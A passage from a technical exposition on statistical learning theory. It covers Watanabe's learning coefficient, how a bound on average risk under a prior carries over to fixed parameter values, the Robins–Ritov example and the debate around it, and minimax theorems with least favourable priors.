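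A larger τ penalises the lucky predictors more. If τ grows with n, but more slowly than n/log n, the limiting error is at most p for every data distribution. The best choice is about √n, which leaves an excess of order 1/√n up to logarithmic factors. In Bayesian terms, letting τ grow means using a prior on the error rate that changes with the sample size. Zhu and colleagues show that any fixed prior on the error rate fails in the same way as τ = 1, even with a full Bayesian posterior that averages over the rate. They leave open whether a growing τ also prevents this failure for the full posterior.

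The data distribution in this construction lies outside the Bayesian model. The model treats label errors as independent of the input, but here every other coordinate carries information about the label. An average over distributions inside the model would not reveal the problem.

### Watanabe's "Bayes generalisation error"

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory studies Bayesian prediction in models such as neural networks and mixtures, where many parameter values can give the same distribution. Let the model be p(x | u), with a parameter u of d coordinates and a prior density φ(u). The Bayesian predictor averages p(x | u) over the posterior. Watanabe (2007), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, defines the Bayes generalisation error G_n as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to this average. It is the predictor's excess risk under logarithmic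 loss. "Bayes" describes the predictor, and the expectation is over training sets from one fixed true distribution:

E_θ[G_n] = λ/n + o(1/n).

Here o(1/n) is a remainder that becomes negligible compared with 1/n as n grows, and λ is the learning coefficient, also called the real log canonical threshold. Watanabe assumes that the parameter set is compact, that the log-likelihood ratio is an analytic function of u, and that some u gives the true distribution exactly.

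*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) sketches where the 1/n comes from. Let F(n) be minus the logarithm of the probability that the Bayesian model gives to n examples. Each new example adds the predictor's logarithmic loss on that example to F. After subtracting the loss of the true distribution, the expected increase from F(n) to F(n + 1) is E_θ[G_n]. After the same subtraction, F(n) grows like λ ln n. Since ln(n + 1) − ln n is about 1/n, E_θ[G_n] is about λ/n.

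The coefficient λ measures how quickly the prior probability of parameters whose divergence from the truth is below ε shrinks as ε goes to zero. Apart from logarithmic factors, this probability shrinks like ε^λ. In a regular model, different parameters give different distributions and the divergence grows quadratically around the true parameter. For the divergence to be below ε, each of the d coordinates must then be within about √ε of its true value, so the probability is of order ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2.

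*Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) gives a singular example. The truth is a standard normal distribution, and the model is a mixture of two normals with three parameters (the two means and the mixing weight). Here λ is 3/4, while d/2 is 3/2. When both means are near zero, the mixing weight can take almost any value. The mixture's mean must be within about √ε of zero, but the components can move apart by about ε^(1/4), so the probability is of order ε^(1/2) · ε^(1/4) = ε^(3/4).

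*Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) therefore defines λ for a combination of model, truth and prior. Hayashi and Watanabe (2019), in *Asymptotic Bayesian Generalization Error in Topic Model and Stochastic Matrix Factorization*, note that the prior does not affect λ if its density stays between two positive constants. But for a normal model with unknown mean u, a true mean of 0 and a prior density proportional to u² near 0, the prior probability that |u| < √ε is of order ε^(3/2), so λ rises from 1/2 to 3/2. This prior makes the predictor itself worse when the true mean is 0, whereas a poor PAC-Bayes prior only weakens a bound.

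Hayashi and Watanabe also compare Bayesian prediction with maximum likelihood in singular models, again for a fixed true distribution. Maximum likelihood has a coefficient above d/2 in these models. The theory does not transfer directly to other training methods. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but not for stochastic gradient descent.

### Finite-sample bounds with the same coefficient

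Watanabe's formula gives no error bound at any particular n. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, use PAC-Bayes methods to get one for Gibbs posteriors. They assume that the random variation in a predictor's excess loss is small when its mean is small, which holds for squared loss with bounded predictions and well-behaved noise. If β is a small enough constant times n, then with probability at least 1 − δ the posterior-averaged excess risk, measured against the best predictor in the model, is at most a constant times

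[λ ln n + ln(2/δ) + C₀]/n,

where C₀ does not depend on n. Wang and Yang describe this as average-case analysis, but the average runs over parameters drawn from the learner's posterior, with the data distribution held fixed.

One of their applications is filling in a matrix from noisy observations of some of its entries. The model represents the matrix as a product of two thinner ones. For a 100 × 10 matrix and an inner dimension of 5, there are 550 parameters, so d/2 is 275. Their formula gives λ = 72.5 if the true matrix has rank 1 and λ = 215 if it has rank 4. The bound is much better than the parameter count suggests when the true matrix has low rank, but a learner can't calculate λ without knowing that rank.

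### What λ implies for an average over truths

Write λ(θ) for the coefficient when θ is true, and let r(θ, A) be the expected value of G_n. At each θ covered by the theory, n · r(θ, A) tends to λ(θ). Because these quantities are non-negative, Fatou's lemma gives a bound in one direction:

lim inf n · r(π, A) ≥ ∫ λ(θ) π(dθ).

The average error therefore can't fall faster than the average coefficient divided by n, but it can fall more slowly or be infinite. Suppose the data are normal with mean θ and variance 1, and the learner uses a standard normal prior for the mean. A direct calculation gives

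r(θ, A) = ½ · [ln((n + 2)/(n + 1)) + (θ² − 1)/((n + 1)(n + 2))].

The parameter set is the whole real line, so Watanabe's compactness assumption fails, but the formula shows that n · r(θ, A) still tends to 1/2 at every θ. At n = 9 the error is 0.043 if θ = 0 and 0.498 if θ = 10, while λ/n is 0.056 in both cases. If θ is drawn from the learner's prior, the average of θ² is 1 and the average error is ½ ln((n + 2)/(n + 1)), which is 0.048 at n = 9. If θ is drawn from a Cauchy distribution, whose variance is infinite, the average error is infinite at every n.

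Compactness removes this problem, but the remainder may still not be uniformly small. In the mixture example, λ is 3/4 when the truth is a single standard normal and 3/2 when it is a mixture of two distinct components, however close together they are. At any fixed n, the expected error can't jump in this way as the components merge, so the approximation λ/n needs larger and larger n to become accurate as the truth approaches the single normal.

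The favourable value λ = 3/4 improves the average only if π gives positive probability to the simple truths where it holds. If π has a density over the three mixture parameters, a single normal has probability zero and λ is 3/2 at almost every truth, so the average error is at least about 3/(2n) for large n. If π instead gives probability 1/2 to the standard normal and spreads the rest smoothly, the average of λ is 9/8.

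Wang and Yang's theorem controls the remainder at each truth, but it doesn't by itself give a bound averaged over truths. For a prior density that is positive around the true parameter, λ is at most d/2, so its average is bounded too. But C₀ can vary with the truth, as in the matrix example, and the theorem doesn't bound its average under π.

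## What does a bound under one prior say about a fixed parameter value?

A bound under one prior need not hold at every parameter value, although a bound that holds at every value also holds under every prior. In the threshold problem, the rule designed for the two-point prior has an average risk of about 0.0005 under that prior, but a risk of about 0.25 at w = 0. The average still limits the risk wherever the prior puts enough weight. Below, "risk" means expected error or excess risk, neither of which can be negative.

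### Density ratio, point mass and Markov

Suppose r(π, A) ≤ ε, and let π′ be a second prior that never gives a set more than K times the probability that π gives it. Its density dπ′/dπ relative to π is then at most K, so

r(π′, A) = ∫ r(θ, A) · (dπ′/dπ)(θ) π(dθ) ≤ K · r(π, A) ≤ Kε.

In the rare-input problem with nine examples, the average error under a uniform prior on p is 0.0045. A prior that is uniform on [0, 0.2] has K = 5, so its average error is at most 0.023, and the exact value is 0.015. The density 1/(2√p) is unbounded near zero, so a prior with that density has no finite K and the argument gives no bound on its average error.

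Two other results are special cases. If π gives a single value θ₀ probability p > 0, let π′ put all its mass on θ₀. Then K = 1/p, and

r(θ₀, A) ≤ ε/p.

This can hold with equality. Suppose the rule for the two-point prior always guesses w = 0.25 when the data don't determine w. Its risk is then 0 at w = 0.25 and 0.5 · 2^(−9) at w = 0.75. The risk at w = 0.75 equals the rule's average risk divided by 1/2.

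For the other case, let B be the set of θ with risk above ε/η, and let π′ be π restricted to B and rescaled. Here K = 1/π(B), so the average risk under π′ is at most ε/π(B). That average is also above ε/η, so π(B) < η. This is Markov's inequality applied to the risk. With η = 1/10, for example, at most a tenth of the prior mass is on parameters with risk above 10ε.

These arguments do not apply to the generalisation gap, because it can be negative. If a rule has an expected gap of 0.3 at one value of θ and −0.3 at another, and the two values are equally probable under the prior, its average gap is zero.

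### A parameter value with zero prior mass

Under a continuous prior, every single value has probability zero, so the bound ε/p is infinite and the risk at such a value can be anything. Suppose y = θx with no noise, so that one example with x ≠ 0 reveals the slope θ. A rule that outputs the correct slope, except when it is exactly 1/2 and the rule outputs 0, has zero average risk under a uniform prior on θ but is always wrong at θ = 1/2.

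This rule works only because data from slope 1/2 look different from data from any other slope, however close. In the threshold problem, neighbouring values of w usually give the same data. With the same n inputs, thresholds w and w′ produce different training sets only if an input falls between them, which has probability at most n|w − w′|. The population error of any fixed predictor also changes by at most |w − w′|. So for every rule,

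|r(w, A) − r(w′, A)| ≤ (n + 1)|w − w′|.

So the isolated exception at w = 1/2 imagined earlier can't occur when the inputs are uniform. Ritov, Bickel and colleagues (2014), in *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*, prove a general version for bounded losses that vary smoothly with the distribution. They show that the risks of any rule under two data distributions differ by at most a constant times the total variation distance between the distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two.

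Continuity turns an average into a bound at each point. Suppose the risk changes by at most κ per unit of w, and let h be its value at some w. On at least one side of w, the risk curve then lies above a triangle of height h and base h/κ, provided that the triangle fits inside [0, 1]. Its area is h²/(2κ). Under a uniform prior the area below the whole curve is the average risk, so

h ≤ √(2κε).

The midpoint rule's risk curve is never steeper than κ = 1/2. With nine examples its average risk is 0.0455, which together with the slope limit implies that its risk is at most √0.0455 ≈ 0.21 at every w. Its true maximum risk is 0.05.

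For an arbitrary rule, we know only that κ = n + 1. No rule has an average below 1/(2(n + 2)), so the bound is never better than √((n + 1)/(n + 2)), which is too close to 1 to be useful. A better argument could not improve it much, because a rule can have a small average risk and still have risk 1 at a particular threshold. One such rule follows the midpoint rule unless 1/2 lies between a and b, in which case it predicts 1 below 1/2 and 0 above. At w = 1/2, the exception always applies and the rule gets every input wrong, for every n. At other thresholds, the exception applies only if no input falls between w and 1/2, which has probability below 2/(n + 1) under the uniform prior. The average risk is below 0.025 with 99 examples and tends to zero as n grows.

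### Shrinking a Gaussian observation

The next example has a smooth but unbounded risk curve. A learner sees one number X from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1, and must predict a fresh draw Z from the same distribution under squared loss. A prediction h has population error E[(h − Z)²] = (h − θ)² + 1. Predicting θ gives the smallest possible error, 1, so the excess error of h is (h − θ)².

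For the rule that predicts cX, the expected excess is the variance of cX plus its squared bias:

E_θ[(cX − θ)²] = c² + (1 − c)²θ².

Under a standard normal prior on θ, the best rule is the posterior mean X/2. Its excess at θ is 1/4 + θ²/4, which averages 1/2 over the prior because θ² has mean 1. The rule that predicts X has excess 1 at every θ. The posterior mean does better when |θ| < √3, which has prior probability 92 per cent, but at θ = 4 its excess is 4.25.

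The gap behaves differently. The expected training error of cX is E_θ[(cX − X)²] = (1 − c)²(1 + θ²). Subtracting this from the population error gives

1 + c² + (1 − c)²θ² − (1 − c)²(1 + θ²) = 1 + c² − (1 − c)² = 2c.

The terms in θ² cancel, so the gap is 1 for X/2 and 2 for X, whatever θ is.

| θ | Training error of X/2 | Population error of X/2 | Gap of X/2 | Excess of X/2 | Excess of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
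| 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 4.25 | 5.25 | 1 | 4.25 | 1 |

A small gap at every θ therefore does not mean a small error at every θ. Shrinking towards the prior mean reduces the gap by making the prediction depend less on X, but it increases the training and test errors together if the prior mean is far from θ. The learner can at least see the training error, and a large one suggests that the prior may be wrong.

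Markov's inequality limits the prior probability of an excess of 4.25 or more to 0.5/4.25, or about 0.12. The actual probability is about 0.00006. The density-ratio bound is infinite for any normal prior wider than the learner's, because the ratio grows without limit in the tails. If θ really comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 16, the average excess of X/2 is 4.25, the same as at θ = 4.

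At any fixed θ, the excess of the posterior mean shrinks as the number of observations n grows. The posterior mean is the sum of the observations divided by n + 1, and its excess is (n + θ²)/(n + 1)². For θ = 4 and n = 100, the excess is 0.0114, compared with 0.0100 for the sample mean.

### The price of a wrong prior

Haussler and colleagues study a learner whose prior π differs from the distribution π* that the true function is drawn from. The labels have no noise. For each input in a fixed sequence, the learner predicts the label that is more probable under its posterior, then sees the true label.

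Let V be the probability under π of all the functions that agree with the true function on the first m inputs. Each mistake eliminates at least half the remaining weight, because at least that much was on functions that gave the wrong label. So for each fixed true function, the learner makes at most log₂(1/V) mistakes on these inputs. With 16 equally weighted functions it makes at most 4 mistakes, and if the prior gives the true function probability 1/1024, it makes at most 10.

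Averaging log₂(1/V) over π* gives

expected mistakes ≤ H + KL,

where H is the entropy of the m labels under π*, and KL is the divergence from the label distribution under π* to the one under π, both in bits. The second term is the penalty for the wrong prior. It has no upper limit, since π can give the true labels as little weight as one likes.

But this bound can greatly overstate the damage. For a class of VC dimension d and independent random inputs, Haussler and colleagues also show that the probability of a mistake after m examples is at most about (2d/m) ln(m/d), for any true function and any prior that gives every achievable labelling some weight. Noise-free examples eliminate wrong functions however much weight the prior gave them, whereas the Gaussian observation never eliminates any value of θ.

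As Majumdar notes, these results for wrong priors are all upper bounds. To get lower bounds on a learner's loss, Majumdar weights the risk at θ by a positive function π(θ), which need not be a probability density, and studies the "prioritized risk".

inf_A sup_θ π(θ) · r(θ, A).

If a rule keeps the weighted risk below ε at every θ, its risk at each θ is at most ε/π(θ). If no rule can get the supremum of the weighted risk below γ, and the supremum is attained, then every rule has risk at least γ/π(θ) at some θ. When the weights lie between 0 and 1, a rule with risk below γ wherever the weight is at least 1/2 must then have risk above 2γ at some other θ.

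One of Majumdar's methods for finding γ reduces estimation to a test between two values. Suppose we have one observation from a normal distribution with variance 1, and the loss is absolute error, with weight 1 at θ = 0 and weight 0.1 at θ = 1. Any estimate gives a test that picks 0 if the estimate is within 1/11 of 0 and picks 1 otherwise. Whenever this test is wrong, the weighted error is at least 1/11. Any test between the two values is wrong with an average probability of at least 0.31, so γ is at least 0.31/11, or about 0.028. A rule with expected error below 0.028 at θ = 0 must therefore have an expected error of at least 0.28 at θ = 1.

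Bayesian inference with prior π does not always minimise the prioritized risk. For estimating a coin's probability of heads, Majumdar constructs a rule with lower prioritized risk than Bayesian inference.

### Logarithmic loss and the prior mass near the truth

Under logarithmic loss, a fixed parameter value has much better protection. Let p_θ(S) be the probability, or density, of n examples under θ. The Bayesian learner predicts each example in turn using the mixture

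p̄(S) = ∫ p_θ(S) π(dθ).

The total excess loss of the Bayesian mixture p̄ over someone who knows that θ₀ is true is ln[p_θ₀(S)/p̄(S)]. If π gives θ₀ probability p, then p̄(S) ≥ p · p_θ₀(S), so the total excess is at most ln(1/p) on every training set. The average excess per example is therefore at most ln(1/p)/n, which is about 0.007 for p = 0.001 and n = 1,000. For the same p, the general bound ε/p would multiply the average risk by 1,000.

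*The Universality Lens* (Feder, Urbanke and Fogel, 2025) shows that the argument extends to a continuous prior. Let N be the set of θ for which the per-example divergence KL(P_θ₀‖P_θ) is at most ρ.

- The mixture is at least π(N) times the average of p_θ(S) over N, so the total excess is at most ln(1/π(N)) plus the excess of that average.
- By Jensen's inequality, the expected excess of the average is at most the average over N of the expected excesses of its members. Each of these is n times a divergence of at most ρ.

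Therefore

expected total excess ≤ nρ + ln(1/π(N)).

Since ρ appears only in the proof, we can choose the ρ that gives the best bound in hindsight. A larger ρ increases the bound's first term, but it also increases the prior mass near the true parameter value.

In the Gaussian model with θ₀ = 4 and 100 examples, the divergence is (θ − 4)²/2, so ρ = 0.005 gives the interval from 3.9 to 4.1, which has prior probability 0.000027. The bound is 0.5 + 10.5 = 11.0, or 0.110 per example. The exact errors from the formula in the last section add up to 9.7, or 0.097 per example. At θ₀ = 0 the exact total is 1.8. The difference of 7.9 is just below 8, the logarithm of the ratio between the prior densities at 0 and 4. A badly centred prior therefore increases the total error, but the increase does not keep growing with n.

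The bound covers the average excess over n successive predictions, the first of which uses no data. To get a bound for one fresh example, a learner can average its n predictive distributions. If the examples are independent, then by convexity the expected excess of the averaged distribution is at most the average of the n expected excesses.

Feder and colleagues use the bound to explain why neural networks with more parameters than training examples can generalise. Many parameter settings produce the same simple distribution, so a nearly uniform prior on the parameters gives that distribution a large weight. With ρ = 1/n, the bound also gives the growth of about λ ln n found in Watanabe's theory.

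Fogel and Feder (2025), in *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss*, don't assume any random source. They take an arbitrary sequence of N examples, predict each one from the other N − 1, and compare the average loss with that of the best single distribution in hindsight. A standard rule for sequences of m possible symbols adds one to each symbol's count, which is also the Bayesian prediction from a uniform prior. If a symbol occurs v times, then holding out one occurrence leaves v − 1, and the rule gives that symbol probability v/(N + m − 1). The best single distribution gives it v/N. The ratio doesn't depend on v, so the average excess is

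ln[(N + m − 1)/N] ≤ (m − 1)/N

on every sequence. Fogel and Feder prove that no learner can improve on the leading term (m − 1)/N in the worst case. Earlier work that they cite had shown that if the symbols are instead independent draws from one distribution, the best worst-case excess is about half as large.

### When natural priors fail in high dimensions

When θ has many coordinates, the prior mass near the truth can be extremely small, and a prior that looks vague can then determine the answer. James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published the best-known example in 1997. *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (2012) describes a version in which each of n people has a list x of d characteristics and a yes-or-no outcome Y, with, for example, n = 1,000 and d = 100,000. Measuring Y is expensive, so the statistician measures it for a person with characteristics x with a chosen probability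 g(x). The probability of "yes" at x is an unknown function β(x), and the aim is to estimate ψ, its average over the population.

A simple frequentist estimate, due to Horvitz and Thompson, assigns 1/g(x) to each measured "yes" and 0 to everything else, then takes the average. Someone with characteristics x contributes g(x) · β(x)/g(x) = β(x) on average, so the estimate is unbiased for every β. If g is always at least 1/2 and n = 1,000, then by Hoeffding's inequality the estimate is within 0.09 of ψ with probability at least 95 per cent, for every β and every d.

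A Bayesian whose prior on β doesn't depend on g will ignore g, because g enters the likelihood only as a known constant factor. Robins and Ritov proved that no estimate that ignores g can be uniformly consistent, meaning close to ψ for all β and g once n is large enough. The 2015 survey *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* describes this as a severe conflict between the likelihood principle and frequentist performance.

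Ritov and colleagues give a short proof with a single characteristic x, uniform on [0, 1]. Divide the interval into far more cells than there are people, so that hardly any cell contains two. In each cell, let g be 3/4 on one half and 1/4 on the other, in a random order. Compare two possible truths:

- If β = 5/8 everywhere, then ψ = 5/8, and 5/8 of the measured outcomes are "yes".
- If β = g, then ψ = 1/2. But people with a high β are measured more often, so the share of "yes" among measured outcomes is (9/16 + 1/16)/(3/4 + 1/4) = 5/8 again.

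Without g, the data look the same in both cases, so an estimate that ignores g must have an expected error of at least about 1/16 in one of them. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is right on average in both. Under a prior that draws β independently in each half-cell, β almost never matches g closely, so the Bayesian estimate can have a tiny error averaged over that prior and still fail when β = g.

Ritov and colleagues also give a numerical example with two unrelated images from a software package, each with 367 × 300 pixels. They add noise of variance 169 to the first and estimate its pixels using a normal prior whose variance, 316, matches the image. The estimate moves each noisy pixel about 35 per cent of the way towards the overall mean, just as X/2 moves X halfway to zero. This reduces the mean squared error per pixel by about 35 per cent. (Ritov and colleagues state 65 per cent, but their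 variances imply an error that is 65 per cent of the original.)

They then estimate a weighted sum of the first image's pixels, using the second image as the weights. The noisy pixels give a root mean squared error of 1.04, and the Bayesian estimates give 19.01, almost all of it bias. Each pixel's bias is small, but the two images happen to be correlated, so the biases add up instead of cancelling.

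Ritov and colleagues prove that if some estimator converges uniformly at rate 1/√n, the posterior converges at that rate too, on a set of parameter values with prior probability one. They warn that the exceptions can include ordinary values. For example, suppose the prior makes the k coordinates of a vector independent normal variables with an unknown common variance. Take the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, and divide it by the square of their average squared deviation. This ratio is 3 for the normal distribution and 1.8 for coordinates spread evenly over an interval. The prior probability that the ratio is below 2.5 is 0.82 for k = 5, 0.27 for k = 50 and 0.0025 for k = 500.

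### Bayesian replies

One reply, from Harmeling and Toussaint (2007) in *Bayesian Estimators for Robins-Ritov's Problem*, is that the bad cases are coincidences, because β and g are unlikely to be correlated if they are chosen independently. Ritov and colleagues answer that this depends on the structure of the functions. Two independent random walks often have a large sample correlation because each tends to drift in one direction, and the same can happen with images.

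Another reply is to let the prior on β depend on g. Ritov and colleagues construct such a prior, and its estimate agrees with the Horvitz–Thompson estimate up to an error of order 1/√n. But the same prior gives inconsistent estimates of other quantities, such as the average outcome among people with a high g. Christopher Sims, the economist Robins and Wasserman were responding to, suggested replacing the data with the weighted outcomes and modelling those. Robins and Wasserman call both methods "frequentist pursuit" and ask why not simply use the frequentist estimate. Sims also proposed assuming that β is smooth, so that data on one person inform the estimates for nearby people. Robins and Wasserman agree that this helps when d is small, but argue that for large d the necessary smoothness is so extreme that it causes a large bias.

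The strongest reply is that the independent prior was never a reasonable way to express ignorance. Selection bias is the difference between the average outcome among those measured and the average in the whole population. In the example with cells, it is 1/8 when β = g and zero when β is constant. Linero (2021), in *In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior*, shows that in a linear model with P characteristics, independent normal priors on the two sets of coefficients give the selection bias a prior variance of about c/P for some constant c. With thousands of characteristics, this prior puts almost all its probability on a selection bias close to zero, and recording more characteristics concentrates it further. If P grows in proportion to n, collecting more data never corrects this. Linero's remedy is to make the outcome model depend on the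 probability of measurement, for Bayesian reasons rather than to copy a frequentist estimate.

Robins and Wasserman had defended independent priors by arguing that learning g, which someone else may have chosen, need not change one's beliefs about β. They add that such priors still allow β and g to be correlated, since one can be certain that both increase with age, for example, and still learn nothing about β from g. Linero's result doesn't contradict this, because it concerns priors without such shared structure. Linero also finds that the problem is less severe when the characteristics are strongly correlated with each other, because the coefficients then have fewer effective dimensions in which to be unrelated.

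## If there is a bound under every prior, is there one for every parameter value?

A rule with a small average risk under one prior can still have a large risk at some parameter value. This can't happen if the rule has a small average risk under every prior, because "every prior" includes those that put all their mass on a single value. It is a weaker claim that for every prior some rule has a small average risk, since the rule can then depend on the prior. Getting a worst-case bound from this weaker claim takes a minimax theorem, which holds only under certain conditions.

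### One rule for all priors, or a rule for each prior

The two claims differ in the order of "there is" and "for every":

one rule: there is a rule A such that r(π, A) ≤ ε for every prior π

a rule for each prior: for every prior π there is a rule A_π such that r(π, A_π) ≤ ε

The first claim implies a uniform bound. If π puts all its mass on a single θ, then r(π, A) = r(θ, A), so r(θ, A) ≤ ε. The rule A does not change with θ, so this bound holds for every θ. The same argument works for the generalisation gap and for high-probability bounds.

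For a bound under every prior to hold at every θ, the priors must include these point masses or the risk must be continuous in θ. For example, the earlier rule for y = θx, which errs only when θ = 1/2, has zero average risk under every prior with a density. In the threshold problem, every rule's risk is continuous in θ, so a bound under every prior with a density is enough.

Having a rule for each prior that meets a bound on average risk is weaker than having one rule that meets the bound at every parameter value. Suppose Θ contains two parameter values and the learner has only two rules. Rule A has risk 0.10 at the first value and 0.30 at the second, and rule C has risk 0.30 at the first and 0.10 at the second. If the prior gives the first value probability p, the average risks are 0.30 − 0.20p for A and 0.10 + 0.20p for C. The smaller average is at most 0.20 for every p, so every prior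 has a rule that meets a bound of 0.20. But each rule has a worst-case risk of 0.30. If the learner tosses a fair coin to choose between A and C, the expected risk is 0.20 at both values.

Both claims fix the sample size n before the prior. If the average error is only known to tend to zero under every prior, the worst-case error need not tend to zero. For the one-block class described earlier, one rule's average error tends to zero under every prior, at a rate that depends on the prior, but no rule has a worst-case error below 1/4 at any n.

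### The Bayes risk as a lower bound

As shown earlier, R(π) ≤ M(Θ) for every prior π, because a rule's average risk can't exceed its worst-case risk. Therefore

sup_π R(π) ≤ M(Θ).

Minimax theorems give conditions under which the two sides are equal. The inequality alone is already useful for showing that no rule can beat a certain worst-case risk. In the threshold problem, the Bayes risk under a uniform prior and the midpoint rule's uniform bound together give

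1/(2(n + 2)) ≤ M(Θ) ≤ 1/(2(n + 1)).

With 99 examples, the minimax risk therefore lies between 0.00495 and 0.00500.

The midpoint rule is the best rule under the uniform prior, but it need not be minimax. With a single example at x, the two bounds are 1/6 and 1/4, and the midpoint rule's risk reaches 1/4 at w = 0. Another rule puts its threshold at 0.4x if the label is 1 and at 0.6 + 0.4x if the label is 0. Integrating its error over x gives a maximum risk of 0.2, reached at w = 0, 1/2 and 1.

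The strength of the lower bound depends on the prior. For two equally probable thresholds a distance t apart, the Bayes risk is t(1 − t)^n/2, by the same calculation as for the earlier two-point prior. With nine examples, t = 0.5 gives 0.0005, which is a valid lower bound on the minimax risk but too small to be useful. Reducing t to 0.1 raises the bound to 0.019, and the uniform prior gives a still higher bound of 0.0455.

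Fano's inequality is a widely used bound of this kind. Let θ be uniform over N values, let the loss be 1 for a wrong guess of θ and 0 for a right one, and let I be the mutual information between θ and the data, in bits. (Mutual information is the average amount by which the data reduce the entropy of θ.) Then

R(π) ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ N.

If there are 1,024 values and the data carry at most 4 bits about θ, every rule is wrong at least half the time on average, and so also in the worst case. Chen and colleagues extend the inequality to any prior and any loss that is either 0 or 1. Their version replaces 1/N with the largest prior probability that any single guess has zero loss.

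Finding a suitable prior is often the hard part. *Minimax redundancy for Markov chains with large state space* (2018) needs a prior over k-state chains that has nearly k² degrees of freedom but still produces chains that mix quickly, and uses random matrices to construct one. Such a prior doesn't have to describe anyone's beliefs, because it appears only in the proof.

### The minimax theorem for finitely many parameter values

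If Θ is finite and the learner can randomise, then

M(Θ) = sup_π R(π),

and some prior attains the supremum. So if every prior has its own rule with average risk at most ε, the minimax risk is also at most ε.

The standard proof is geometric. Suppose Θ has k members.

- Represent each rule by a point with k coordinates, which are its risks at the k parameter values.
- Choosing between two rules with a biased coin gives a point on the line segment between their points. The set of all achievable points is therefore convex.
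- Pick any number v below M(Θ). Every rule has a risk above v somewhere, so no achievable point lies in the region where all k coordinates are at most v.
- Two convex sets that don't overlap have a hyperplane between them. This gives weights p₁ to p_k, not all zero, such that the weighted sum of the coordinates is at least as large at every achievable point as at any point of the region.
- No weight can be negative, because the region extends to minus infinity in every coordinate. After rescaling to add up to 1, the weights form a prior.
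- The point (v, …, v) is in the region and has weighted average v, so every rule has average risk at least v under this prior.

So for every v below M(Θ) there is a prior π with R(π) ≥ v, which gives the equality. Without randomisation, the set of achievable points need not be convex. In the example with rules A and C, the set contains only (0.10, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.10), and no prior has a Bayes risk above 0.20 even though the best worst-case risk is 0.30.

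Randomisation is unnecessary when averaging the possible decisions is at least as good as picking one at random. In the stochastic optimisation problem of *Geometry, Local Minimax Risk, and the Limits of Sample Average Approximation* (2026), the loss is affine in the decision, so replacing a random decision with its mean leaves the risk unchanged at every parameter value. In the threshold problem, the error |v − w| is convex in the chosen threshold v, so replacing a random threshold with its mean can't increase the risk.

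### Least favourable priors

A least favourable prior π* is one with the largest possible Bayes risk. If the minimax equality holds and A* is a minimax rule, then

R(π*) ≤ r(π*, A*) ≤ M(Θ) = R(π*),

so A* is also a best rule under π*. The converse can fail if π* has more than one best rule. In the two-rule example, the prior with p = 1/2 is least favourable, and A and C are both best under it, but neither is minimax.

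*Bayesimax Theory* (Vangala, 2025) proves that a best rule under π is minimax if its risk at every θ is at most R(π), its average risk under π. Any other rule has an average risk under π of at least R(π), so its worst-case risk is also at least R(π). One can therefore guess a prior, work out its best rule and check whether that rule's maximum risk equals its average risk.

For a case where this works, suppose each label is 1 with unknown probability θ, and the learner predicts the next label y with a number h under the loss (h − y)². The excess risk of h is (h − θ)². After k ones in n examples, let the prediction be

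h = (k + √n/2)/(n + √n).

The variance of h is nθ(1 − θ)/(n + √n)², and its squared bias is n(½ − θ)²/(n + √n)². The terms in θ cancel in the sum, so the expected excess is 1/(4(1 + √n)²) at every θ. The rule h is the posterior mean under the prior with density proportional to [θ(1 − θ)]^(√n/2 − 1), so it is the best rule under that prior. Because its risk is also constant, h is minimax and the prior is least favourable.

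With nine examples, the rule predicts (k + 1.5)/12 and has an expected excess of 1/64 (about 0.016). Predicting the observed frequency k/9 has a worst-case excess of 1/36 (about 0.028). The least favourable density is proportional to √(θ(1 − θ)) when n = 9 and to [θ(1 − θ)]⁴ when n = 100, so it concentrates around 1/2 as n grows. Because this prior changes with the planned sample size, it is hard to interpret as a belief about θ.

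The least favourable prior also depends on whether the risk is the population error or the excess risk. These differ by L*(θ), which is the same for every rule. Subtracting such a term does not change which rule is best under a given prior, but it can change which prior is least favourable. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses the first fact to show that the minimax rules for loss and for regret are each best under their own least favourable priors. In the example above, always predicting 1/2 has a population error of 1/4 at every θ, and no rule has a smaller error at θ = 1/2. The least favourable prior for population error therefore puts all its mass on 1/2, and a minimax rule can ignore the data.

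Least favourable priors often give no weight to easy parameter values. Tanaka (2018), in *Quantum Minimax Theorem*, considers three quantum states, one of which is perfectly distinguishable from the other two. The least favourable prior gives that state probability zero and the other two probability 1/2 each. *Selecting the Best Arm in One-Shot Multi-Arm RCTs* (2025) shows that, in the problem of choosing the best of J treatments, some least favourable prior is supported on at most J points, which makes it much easier to find.

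If swapping two treatments leaves the problem unchanged, the search can be narrowed further to symmetric priors. R(π) is concave because it is a minimum of functions that are linear in π, so averaging a least favourable prior with its mirror image gives another least favourable prior. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) uses this argument to show that its minimax-regret strategy is best under a symmetric prior.

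### Infinitely many parameter values

For infinite Θ, the equality needs either conditions on the problem or a broader notion of prior. Duanmu and colleagues derive several versions from one general theorem:

| Parameter set Θ | Risk as a function of θ | Priors that give equality |
|---|---|---|
| Compact | Upper semicontinuous for every rule | Ordinary priors |
| Totally bounded, separable metric space | Lipschitz, with the same constant for every rule | Ordinary priors |
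| Any | Bounded for every rule | Finitely additive priors |
| Any | Any | Priors with infinitesimal probabilities |

The first two rows also require a finite minimax risk. A set of real numbers is compact if it is bounded and contains its limit points. A space is totally bounded if, for any given radius, finitely many balls of that radius can cover it. For example, the open interval from 0 to 1 is totally bounded but not compact. Upper semicontinuity means that the risk at θ is at least as large as any limit of risks at values approaching θ. A Lipschitz condition limits how steeply the risk can change.

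The threshold problem meets the conditions in the first row. Its parameter set [0, 1] is compact, and the last section showed that no rule's risk can change by more than n + 1 per unit of w. A least favourable prior therefore exists, and the minimax risk equals the largest Bayes risk. The calculations above give only bounds on the minimax risk, not its exact value.

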